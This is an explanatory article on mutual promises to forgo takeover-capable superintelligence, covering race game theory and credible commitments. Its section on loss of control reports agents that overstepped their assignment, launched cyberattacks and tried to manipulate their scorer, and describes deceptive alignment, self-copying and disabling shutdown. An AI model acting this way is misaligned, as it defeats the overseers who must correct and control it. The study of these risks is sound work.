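# Credible commitments to forgo superintelligence and the willingness to slow AI development

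## What it would mean to give up takeover-capable superintelligence

Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Several AI companies openly aim to build it. Critics fear that such a system could escape human control or let its owner dominate everyone else. One proposed answer is for companies and states to promise each other not to build any AI strong enough to take over the world. Supporters argue that companies and states hurry mainly because each fears losing to the others. If all of them believed the promise, supporters say, they could also slow down, and people would still enjoy most of what AI offers in medicine and material wealth.

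The idea has become more urgent in 2026 because AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI builds more capable AI with less and less human work. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated research could carry AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the loop is emerging across the industry, including at his own company. On November 30 he and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, each published proposals for keeping progress within safer bounds, but both still intend to build more capable systems. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a halt "both infeasible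 and undesirable", and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), by Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman, calls it imperative to go on building smarter AI. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reports that experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027, so there may be little time to settle the matter.

### What "takeover-capable" adds to "superintelligence"

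Most definitions of superintelligence compare machines with people. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. This petition concerns systems that would outperform all humans by a wide margin on essentially every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses nearly the same definition. It reserves the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for systems that perform at human level across all cognitive domains.

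A promise that defines superintelligence by comparison with human abilities can cover the wrong systems. An AI could outdo every mathematician and chemist and still pose little danger of takeover, perhaps because it answers one question at a time and never pursues a goal over months. Another could be mediocre at many things people value but good enough at hacking, persuasion and military planning to overpower governments. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered several thresholds, including the point at which machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. He had not heard of a good threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubted that one exists.

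A takeover-capable superintelligence is AI so far beyond human ability that it, or whoever commands it, could seize lasting control over humanity despite resistance. The term refers to this power, not to test scores. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Andrew Critch and David Krueger, 2020) describes a similar idea, "prepotent" AI, whose deployment would transform humanity's habitat and which humanity could not stop. Its examples include AI that copies itself and consumes the Earth's resources too quickly for anyone to intervene, and AI that manipulates nations into ceding control of their resources. An exam in mathematics or programming would not reveal either ability.

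The more precise definition is harder to test. Nobody can safely run a takeover as a test, and the outcome would also depend on factors outside the system itself, such as how many copies are running, how good the world's defenses are and who gives the orders. The phrase "or whoever commands it" adds another problem, since a great power with a large army might need only a modest program to gain a decisive advantage. The term is useful only if the AI's own abilities supply most of the advantage. In practice, inspectors would have to measure a proxy, such as the amount of computation used in training.

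### Loss of control and decisive strategic advantage

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside effective human control in a way that people cannot reverse. In 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) reportedly went beyond their assignment, launched cyber operations against unrelated targets and tried to manipulate the system that scored their work. NDTV Profit describes the tangible damage as slight. The incident was not a loss of control in this sense, because people regained control of the agents.

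*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) briefly describes how a case without recovery might go. AI systems come to outthink people, and their goals differ from human interests. Such a system may work out that it does best by appearing cooperative during training and gaining power later. By the time anyone discovers the deception, it may have made many copies of itself and compromised the mechanisms meant to shut it down. Nobody can measure the likelihood of this directly, so estimates rest on expert opinion. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks.

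The other fear is that people might use superintelligence to dominate other people. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They call the worst use of it "trampling", where one country undermines the survival of another. The advantage need not belong to a state. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that a group of people might use AI to seize power and so disempower everyone else.

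Patell and Guest are far from sure that such an advantage is possible. A country that wanted to overpower a nuclear-armed state would first have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, and many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. But even if the advantage is impossible, a government that expects a rival to gain it may strike first or push its own AI program forward recklessly.

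Anyone who fears loss of control has reason to go slowly, whoever is building the system, but anyone who fears a rival's advantage has reason to hurry. A developer with both fears may speed up while wishing that everybody would stop, which is why Scher and colleagues describe a collective action problem.

### Forgoing, delaying, pacing and restraint in use

Proposals for avoiding these dangers often sound alike, and people on both sides of the debate confuse them. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the rate at which the most capable AI improves, and a pause is a slowdown in which that rate falls to zero. Someone could still eventually build a takeover-capable system after either one.

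Forgoing such a system means promising not to build it at all. The physicist Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), wants humanity to "close the gates" to superintelligence and build other things instead. He would also exclude AGI, which makes his limit stricter than a ban on takeover-capable systems alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion by elimination, because not building superintelligence is the only plan he knows of that avoids handing power to machines and is less likely to fail than the others.

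To *delay* superintelligence is to build it later, once some condition holds. The *Statement on Superintelligence* proposes a delay, although newspapers often call it a ban. Its signatories want a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Scher and colleagues would stop development for as long as safety requires, potentially for decades. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposed deal for a shorter delay, in which the United States and China would verify each other's slowdown while companies moved toward superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

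While it lasts, a delay may look the same as forgoing superintelligence, but everyone who expects development to restart has reason to prepare for it. The two also need different institutions. Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* between "red-lighting", which halts progress, and "green-lighting", in which some authority approves further steps once they are safe enough. He thinks an international body would find it difficult to approve such steps unless member countries shared algorithms and other secrets. Parties that permanently forgo a system never need anyone to approve building it, though they still have to agree on which systems are forbidden.

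Since 2026, the companies have used the word *pacing* for slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses it to mean that developers should keep the same goal but slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects that this is like driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down from 90 kilometers an hour does not help much if the driver has no idea where the edge is. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he currently believes that it can be done.

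*Restraint in use* allows a country to build the system. In the version that Patell and Guest examine, the United States might one day have AI that would let it easily overpower its adversaries, and it would commit in advance not to do so. They present this as an option worth considering, without claiming it is the best. It addresses only the fear of a rival's advantage. A pledge by the people in command does not protect against an AI that has stopped obeying them, and other countries would have to rely on the pledge when they could no longer punish a breach.

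OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 shows how easily forgoing superintelligence can be confused with pacing its development. The company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, but its commitment is conditional. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman wants limits on how far AI may surpass people. The proposal is closer to pacing because those limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow.

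### The argument as a chain of four claims

The case for a mutual promise to forgo takeover-capable superintelligence rests on four claims:

1. Companies and states race largely because each fears that a rival will get superintelligence first.
2. A mutual promise not to build it, if everyone believes the promise, removes that fear.
3. Once the fear is gone, slowing down costs each of them little.
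4. Enough of AI's benefits survive the slowdown for people to accept it.

Much testimony suggests that fear of rivals is a motive. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has indicated that he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him. Part of Amodei's argument against stopping is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Governments may also treat a foreign company as an arm of its state. Patell and Guest quote research on Chinese military analysts, who saw Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American power.

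However, people in a race have an incentive to blame their rivals for it. The first reason OpenAI gave for building superintelligence, in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), was that it would lead to a much better world. Profit is another motive that doesn't depend on fear of domination. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, the largest such offering in history according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A promise that ended the fear of domination would leave in place whatever pressure comes from hope and profit.

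The promise must also be a credible commitment, which in international relations means one that others believe the party will uphold. It fails if a party can cheat in secret. Carlsmith expects research on algorithms to be much harder to monitor than large stocks of chips, and as algorithms improve, any chips that escape inspection become more dangerous. The promise also fails if it leaves out a capable developer. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the agreement elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports one expert's view that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear arms treaties.

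Developers could keep a promise to forgo takeover-capable systems without slowing down. Companies could still compete at full speed for customers, and armies could still compete for AI that falls short of takeover but would win a war. The promise makes slowing down a small sacrifice only if takeover-capable systems were most of what the parties were competing for. Developers who had all raced to just below the threshold for takeover capability could also cross it quickly, and everyone would know this. A slower race would give companies time to earn back what they have spent on data centers, though it would probably lower share prices too. Patients would wait longer for cures. Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. Carlsmith accepts that restraint delays benefits for people now alive, but he still finds the case for an ideal form of it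 strong. His doubts are mostly about whether countries could carry it out well.

The claim about benefits depends on how much can be done with tool AI, which is powerful at given tasks but lacks the combination of autonomy, generality and superhuman ability. In the web edition of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre observes that narrow systems already surpass people at their particular tasks, and proposes to speed up medicine by giving such tools to biologists, chemists and medical researchers. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that requires systems close to the prohibited level of capability, keeping the promise would mean giving up far more than Aguirre supposes. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty, which would preserve access to today's AI, gives up some beneficial capabilities. People might also refuse the bargain because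 they do not trust that the remaining benefits will reach them.

A failure at one of these points need not make the promise useless. If fear drives only half of the race, a promise that others believe would still remove half of the pressure, and legislation might reduce some of the rest. A promise that nobody believes is worse, because the fear remains and any party that keeps its word falls behind.

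## How a mutual promise to abstain changes the incentive to race

A state can fear superintelligence and still have a good reason to build it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, imagine that the United States is close to building such a system and believes it has a 90% chance of keeping control of it and a 10% chance of losing control, which would threaten human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A government that considers those two outcomes equally bad will go ahead, because it prefers a 10% chance of disaster to a 20% chance.

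Now suppose China promises not to build superintelligence, and the United States lowers its estimate from 20% to 5% as a result. The United States would then do better to hold back, even though its opinion of its own system has not changed. This is the main argument for a mutual promise. However, the example leaves out the benefits of winning and whether China would want to keep its word.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can take both into account. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, began the formal study of AI races. In its model, competing developers decide how much safety to give up for speed, and knowing too much about a rival's progress can make a disaster more likely. The harm from a disaster could never exceed the value of winning in this model. Later work drops this limit,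 which greatly affects whether a promise can hold.

### A race between two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the choice between racing and a moratorium. It is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors, including Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

In the model, two states each choose once, either to race toward superintelligence or to pause and put safety first. The winner keeps control of its system with probability s. For a state that pauses, s is 1, meaning no risk, while for a state that races it is 0.85, meaning a 15% chance of catastrophe if that state wins. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, including the one that Scher and colleagues cite. Those surveys concern advanced AI in general, so they do not measure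 how much danger a race adds.

There are reasons to expect racing to add some risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. The assumption that a pause carries no risk at all is more generous.

A safe win is worth 1 to a state. Losing to a rival that keeps control of its system is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing, and if W is 0, it does as well as the winner. If the winner loses control, both states get −C, where C is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence. A state's expected payoff is therefore

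(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)C] + (chance of losing) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C],

where s is its own safety level and r is its rival's.

The chance of winning depends on the capability gap, Δ, and on technological uncertainty, σ. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50% when the states are level and approaches 100% as the lead grows. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where the boost B is (1 − s)/σ. With σ = 0.1, B is 1.5, so racing alone multiplies a state's odds by about 4.5, which raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82% if the two states are evenly matched.

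### When a state prefers to pause

A state that pauses gives up some of its chance of winning, and in return its system is safe if it does win. Let P be the state's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If its rival is also pausing, the state does better to pause when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1.

This is the cooperation threshold. If the rival is racing, a pause protects the state much less, because the rival's dangerous system will probably arrive first. The state then does better to pause only when

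C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1,

which is the unilateral threshold. Some intermediate lines in the paper's appendix contain misprints, but both results follow from the payoff formula.

For evenly matched states with σ = 0.1 and W = 1, the cooperation threshold is 1.59 and the unilateral threshold is 8.86. Winning is worth 1 here and losing safely is worth 0. A state will therefore keep to a mutual pause only if it thinks that a catastrophe is at least 1.59 times as far below losing as winning is above it. To pause alone, it must think that a catastrophe is almost nine times as far below. The payoff formula gives these expected payoffs to one state for three values of C:

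| C | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing no matter what its rival does, although both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A bare promise to pause would achieve nothing because each state would gain by breaking it. When C is 10, each state pauses no matter what its rival does, so no promise is necessary.

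When C is 3, a state's best choice depends on what its rival does. If the rival pauses, the state gets 0.50 by pausing too and only 0.33 by racing, so it has no reason to cheat. If it expects the rival to race, it will race too, because racing gets it −0.03 and pausing gets it −0.19. Both the mutual pause and the mutual race are stable, and the states end up in whichever one they expect.

A promise can help here because it only has to make each side confident enough that the other will pause. Roussel and colleagues do not calculate the confidence required, but it follows from their formula. When C is 2, a state should pause if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will pause. The figure falls to 48% when C is 3, and to 13% when C is 6.

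### Leads, doubts and unequal fears

Roussel and colleagues divide the possible situations into four "worlds". In Preemption both states race, as at C = 1, and in Safe Harmony both pause, as at C = 10. Trust lies between the two thresholds. The fourth, Subversion, arises when one state has a substantial lead.

Suppose C is still 3 but Δ is 0.2, so the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. The leader now prefers to pause even if the laggard races. The laggard prefers to race, because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The laggard would have the stronger incentive to break a mutual promise to pause, so inspectors would have to watch its smaller program at least as closely as the leader's.

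The leader's restraint might even do harm. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between the United States and China. In its calculations, if the follower keeps racing, two limits on the leader make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but make a catastrophe more likely overall. This cannot happen in Roussel and colleagues' model, where a race is equally dangerous whoever wins it and a pause is always safe.

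The thresholds also depend on how much the winner gains. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the cooperation threshold between evenly matched states drops to 0.81 and the unilateral threshold to 5.91. Greater uncertainty also lowers both thresholds, because a sprint improves the odds less when luck plays a larger part. With W at 1 and σ at 0.2, they are 0.76 and 2.16. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, but this does not fit the formula well, since one of the two states always wins.

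In the model, a higher risk of catastrophe from racing would make states more willing to stop together but much less willing to stop alone. If the risk is 30% instead of 15%, the cooperation threshold falls from 1.59 to 0.58, but the unilateral threshold rises from 8.86 to about 21. This is because the model links risk to speed, so a state that races more recklessly also races faster.

Both states must also be worried enough. If one puts C at 3 and the other puts it at 1, the less worried state will race, and the more worried state will expect this and race as well. Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing open letters, polls and new government AI safety institutes. These are evidence of growing concern, but they do not establish the value of C, because a government can dread a catastrophe and still consider it only slightly worse than defeat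 by a rival.

### From pausing to giving up superintelligence

In this model, a mutual pause only delays superintelligence. One of the two states still builds it, safely, and gains the resulting advantage. The pause is worth 0.50 to each of two evenly matched states because each has an even chance of being the winner. If both states instead promised to forgo takeover-capable superintelligence, there would be no winner, and each state would have to judge what the world is worth without one.

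A small extension covers this case. It is this reference's own and does not come from Roussel and colleagues. Let v be the value of abstaining, which is what the world without superintelligence is worth to a state when a safe win is worth 1. A state that keeps the promise gets v. A state that secretly races succeeds with probability q and then gets s − (1 − s)C, as before. If it fails, it gets v − k, where k is the penalty. When its rival is keeping the promise, a state does better to keep it too if

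C ≥ [s − v − k(1 − q)/q]/(1 − s).

With s at 0.85, the formula gives these results:

| Value of abstaining (v) | Penalty (k) | Cheat's chance of success (q) | Lowest C at which abstaining is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | any | 5.67 |
| 0.5 | 0 | any | 2.33 |
| 0.8 | 0 | any | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 2.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

If people can have 80% of the value of a safe win without superintelligence, a state has little reason to cheat unless it hardly minds a catastrophe. If they can have only half, the state will keep the promise only if it fears a catastrophe much more or expects others to catch and punish it. Even a small penalty of 0.1 deters cheating as much as raising v from 0.5 to 0.8, if three out of four attempts to cheat fail. Detection without a penalty does not deter cheating in this model. When k is zero, q drops out of the formula, because a state that tries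 to cheat and fails is no worse off than if it had kept the promise.

The penalty could be the end of the agreement. If v is 0.5 and C is 1, a renewed race between evenly matched states with W = 1 is worth about 0.28 to each, so a cheat would lose roughly 0.22 if the agreement collapsed. Keeping the promise is then the better choice if cheating has less than about a 53% chance of success. But the honest state would lose just as much from the collapse, and a potential cheat may doubt that its rival would restart the race.

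Giving up superintelligence is in one way harder to sustain than delaying it. A mutual pause between evenly matched states is worth 0.50 and has a cooperation threshold of 1.59. A mutual promise to abstain with v at 0.5 is worth the same, but its threshold without a penalty is 2.33. A state that cheats on a delay and fails loses to a rival that was working carefully toward the same goal. If everyone else has abandoned the goal, a state that cheats has no competitor, and the promise does not reduce what it can win.

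*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, gives the same result when v and k are both zero. If superintelligence carries a 10% risk of doom, states can agree not to build it when doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. At a 1% risk, doom must be at least 99 times as bad. The author considers a ratio of nine conservative and notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

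One commenter on the post objected that getting superintelligence soon could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. That leader would put a low value on abstaining, however much it was worth to the country. How high v can go depends largely on how much medical progress and material wealth people could have without superintelligence.

### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

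Researchers disagree about whether the real race is a prisoner's dilemma (as at C = 1) or a trust dilemma (as at C = 3). In a trust dilemma, each side wants to keep the promise as long as the other does.

People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both premises and argue that they lead to the trust dilemma. If both are true, a rival that is falling behind has reason to attack the leader's data centers before the system is ready. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states that understood these risks would race only if they expected others to.

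In the paper's example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do so. The numbers are not estimates, and a supporter of racing would deny that mutual cooperation is worth so much more to a state than being the only one to race.

Katzke and Futerman also doubt that commitments can do much by themselves. In their view, no realistic commitment could change what a state gains or loses by cheating when its survival is at stake. They put more faith in verification, which lets each side see that the other is still cooperating. They think even quite imperfect verification would be enough, because states need only be confident enough, not certain.

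Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, seem from their title to take the opposite view. In their model, two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace, and exactly one of them is certain to develop AGI first. The country that does so gets A, and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of being first. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if

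(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose that being first is worth 10, being second is worth 4, and x is 0.2. The left side is then 1.8. If the loss from the added danger is less than that, both countries accelerate. If it is greater, both going slowly and both racing are stable outcomes, which is the situation that Katzke and Futerman describe. The two papers therefore disagree less about the logic than their titles suggest. Their disagreement is about how large the danger is compared with the prize, which nobody has measured. The RAND model also cannot show what would happen if both countries gave up AGI, because it assumes that one of them will get it.

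Other models also suggest that cooperation may be possible. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, argues that joint spending on safety becomes more valuable as more developers take part, so a well-designed agreement could make cooperation the best choice whatever others do. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding risks that build up over time to the model could create conditions for cooperation. *Agreements Have a Clock* concludes that both countries would gain from mutual restraint and could use some of the gains to pay for verification, but that each would still have an incentive to advance in secret.

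Supporters of racing put most weight on how bad it would be to lose. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that deterrence works for nuclear weapons because a country under attack can fire back, but that if a rival secretly builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, there is no time to build one in reply. The paper answers that the harm from losing does not affect whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. This is correct. A state that knows its rival is abstaining does not risk defeat, so W does not appear in the formula for the extension above.

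In practice, a state does not know whether its rival will abstain, and the worse losing would be, the surer it must be before it abstains itself. Suppose that the risk of doom is 10%, winning is worth 1 and doom is worth −19. If losing is worth −1, a state should abstain when it is at least 47% sure that its rival will. If losing is worth −3, it should be at least 64% sure. Ash's worry is therefore a reason to ask for better verification, and a reason to refuse an agreement only if nobody can provide that.

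### How large the prize is

All these calculations depend on what the winner of a race would gain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that supporters of racing overestimate this gain. A very advanced AI might let a country dominate others that have only today's systems, but still give it no decisive advantage over a country one step behind. In their example, a decisive advantage might require AI at level 30 while rivals are at level 15, and such a large lead is hard to get. Followers can train their own systems on a leader's answers. States can also steal the model itself. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and only level 5 would reliably keep out the most capable governments. A country that expects to lose might also turn to sabotage or missile strikes.

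They admit it is an open question whether anyone could build such a lead. Recursive self-improvement could let the leader pull away quickly, and a decisive advantage becomes more plausible the faster that improvement happens.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a smaller prize means a smaller W. For evenly matched states with σ at 0.1, the cooperation threshold falls to zero once W is below about 0.39, so each state would keep to a mutual pause even if it considered a catastrophe no worse than getting nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs are less favorable to cooperation. Before they discount the prize, they give each country 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. A country that races alone gets 4, and its rival gets nothing. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but it would become a trust dilemma if the payoff for racing alone fell below 3. That is plausible, since a lone racer would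 face many of the same dangers as two racers.

### Profit and power below superintelligence

Abraham and colleagues offer a way to test how much the remaining competition for customers and weapons would matter. In a second version of their model, the countries choose their pace in round after round, and AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p. Meanwhile, they earn ordinary returns from improving AI. Let R be what each country earns per round when both go at the normal pace, and let F be what a country earns by accelerating alone. If each country chooses a pace and sticks to it, mutual caution is stable when

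[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < R − F.

In the earlier example, caution was stable when c was above 1.8. Now suppose that accelerating alone earns just 0.1 more per round than mutual caution. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, c must be above 2.7 for caution to remain stable. If the chance is 2%, c must be above 6.7, because the countries collect ordinary returns for much longer before AGI arrives.

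If we replace AGI with superintelligence in the formula and everyone keeps the promise, superintelligence never arrives and the left side becomes zero. Mutual caution is then stable only if R is greater than F. This is unlikely in a competitive market, where a company that improves its products faster than its rivals can take their customers. On this reading, the objection succeeds, because the promise would end the race for superintelligence but leave the commercial race much as it was.

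The result is more hopeful if each side can respond to what the other does. Abraham and colleagues consider a rule under which both countries go slowly until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, this rule can keep both countries going slowly as long as they earn more that way than they would if both accelerated. Companies that spend enormous sums on data centers mainly to keep up with each other could meet this condition, but not if faster progress enlarged the whole market by more than it cost. The rule also fails if a country can speed up without anyone noticing.

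Military competition may be less urgent than it looks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite historical research suggesting that countries are unlikely to quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance, partly because military strength depends on having large numbers of weapons. If so, a country loses little by reaching a given level of AI some months after its rival. But Katzke and Futerman, who are among the strongest supporters of an agreement on superintelligence, do not expect states to stop competing over other kinds of AI. They think arms control for AI in general would probably fail because military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart.

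States might still have to slow that wider competition to protect the promise, because a state that cheats from just below the forbidden level is more likely to succeed. In the extension above, with v at 0.5 and a penalty of 0.1, increasing q from 0.25 to 0.75 raises the lowest workable C from 0.33 to 2.11. Governments that wanted the promise to last would then have a reason to accept a slowdown even if ordinary competition gave them none.

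## What makes a promise to abstain believable

In a race between two states, each should hold back once it is confident enough that the other will do the same. Declaring good intentions does little to create this confidence, because a state that plans to cheat would declare them too. Game theorists call a promise credible only if whoever made it will still find it worth keeping when the time comes.

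Patell and Guest examine several ways a state could make such a promise about powerful AI. They consider promises about how to use the technology and set aside agreements not to build superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues consider the only acceptable answer to the risk of AI takeover. Much of the reasoning still applies to those agreements, although some of the difficulties are smaller if nobody gains overwhelming power.

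### Why overwhelming power makes promises hard to believe

A penalty that deters a state today may not deter it later. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A fine of $1 trillion would hurt the United States now, but if AI made its economy ten times as large, the fine would hurt no more than a $100 billion fine would today. The country might also have become too powerful for anyone to make it pay.

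The type shift problem is that a peaceful state may become aggressive after making a promise, because its leaders are replaced or change their minds, perhaps especially when domination comes within reach. Formal models of promises usually exclude this possibility by assuming that a state is either peaceful or aggressive and stays that way. No official has ever held as much power as a decisive strategic advantage would bring, so past conduct is weak evidence of how anyone would behave with that much power.

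Even a little doubt that the United States will stay peaceful could be enough to cause a war. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival can either attack before the United States gets its advantage or wait and risk being dominated. It will wait only if the chance that a peaceful United States turns aggressive is no higher than the harm of a war divided by the harm of American domination. If the rival considers domination 20 times as bad as a war, that chance must be 5% or less.

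The requirement is looser if the rival doubts that the United States will ever be in that position. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that the United States would get it. The overall risk then stays within 5% as long as the rival puts the chance of American aggression at no more than 20%. These numbers are illustrative, but Patell and Guest expect real adversaries to have such doubts and think partial reassurance might therefore be enough. A rival that expected to catch up eventually would also need reassurance only until then.

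### Penalties, payments and deposits

*Tying hands* means setting up a penalty for breaking a promise later. A president might publicly vow that the United States will use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the vow would damage the country's reputation. In the model, this works if the damage is at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain from domination. Peaceful and aggressive governments would then both make and keep the promise, so the rival would not need to know which kind it faced.

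Damage to a state's reputation is probably not a large enough penalty by itself. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if their own country benefits. Other states usually punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the state that broke it, but this matters less to a state that no longer needs them. Congress could increase the penalty at home by requiring presidents to consult it before a first strike, but Patell and Guest warn that the wording of such a law would matter a great deal. A bill that failed in 2014 covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, so it might not have covered an attack with AI-designed weapons, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

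*Sunk costs* are costs that a state pays up front, whatever it does later. A government could, for example, spend heavily on research into making AI systems obey published limits. This would be poor evidence of restraint, partly because governments and companies want obedient AI anyway. A deeper problem is that an aggressive state gains more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early war. Suppose domination is worth 10 to the aggressive state and either state would lose 3 in a war. The aggressive state would pay up to 13 to avoid the war and dominate later, while the peaceful state would pay no more than 3. Any payment large enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore also deter the peaceful one.

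*Installment costs*, such as the yearly bill for continuing the same research, fall due in the future, but again regardless of how the state behaves. They fail for the same reason as sunk costs, because an aggressive state would keep paying until it was ready to strike.

*Reducible costs* are costs that a state pays in advance and recovers by keeping its word. The United States could give money or computer chips to an independent third party to hold in escrow, and the third party would keep them if the United States broke its promise. Patell and Guest consider this one of the more promising mechanisms, although governments have hardly any experience using it to signal restraint.

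It is unclear when the third party should return the deposit. If it returned the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive state could wait until it had its property back and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction while the United States still uses them remotely. The host could then hold the chips indefinitely, and seize or destroy them after a breach.

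The right size for the deposit is just as hard to settle. An amount Congress would accept might look trivial to a country that AI had made rich. One speculative answer is to deposit things that AI could not make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts. A state with overwhelming force might also take its property back. But if the host could destroy the deposit at the first sign of an attack, the state would have to strike the host and its main victim at the same time.

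A penalty could also take effect automatically. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, if a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return after a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. No great power could therefore use its veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany reported a violation in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month over the objections of Russia and China. Patell and Guest imagine a similar rule for AI, such as a switch that cuts the power to crucial military data centers when it detects an American first strike. However, a harsher penalty would give an enemy more to gain by faking the evidence that triggers it.

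### Making a breach impossible

A state could also give up the ability to break its promise, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. It might build only AI systems that cannot design decisive new weapons, or systems that refuse to design them even when their own government asks. An adversary certain of this would no longer have any reason to fear American AI.

Nobody can yet give such a guarantee. Users often get AI systems to do things that the developers tried to prevent. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can cheaply remove its trained refusals. Leaving out the dangerous abilities is also hard, because they may emerge as a system becomes more generally capable, and the developers would then have to find and suppress them.

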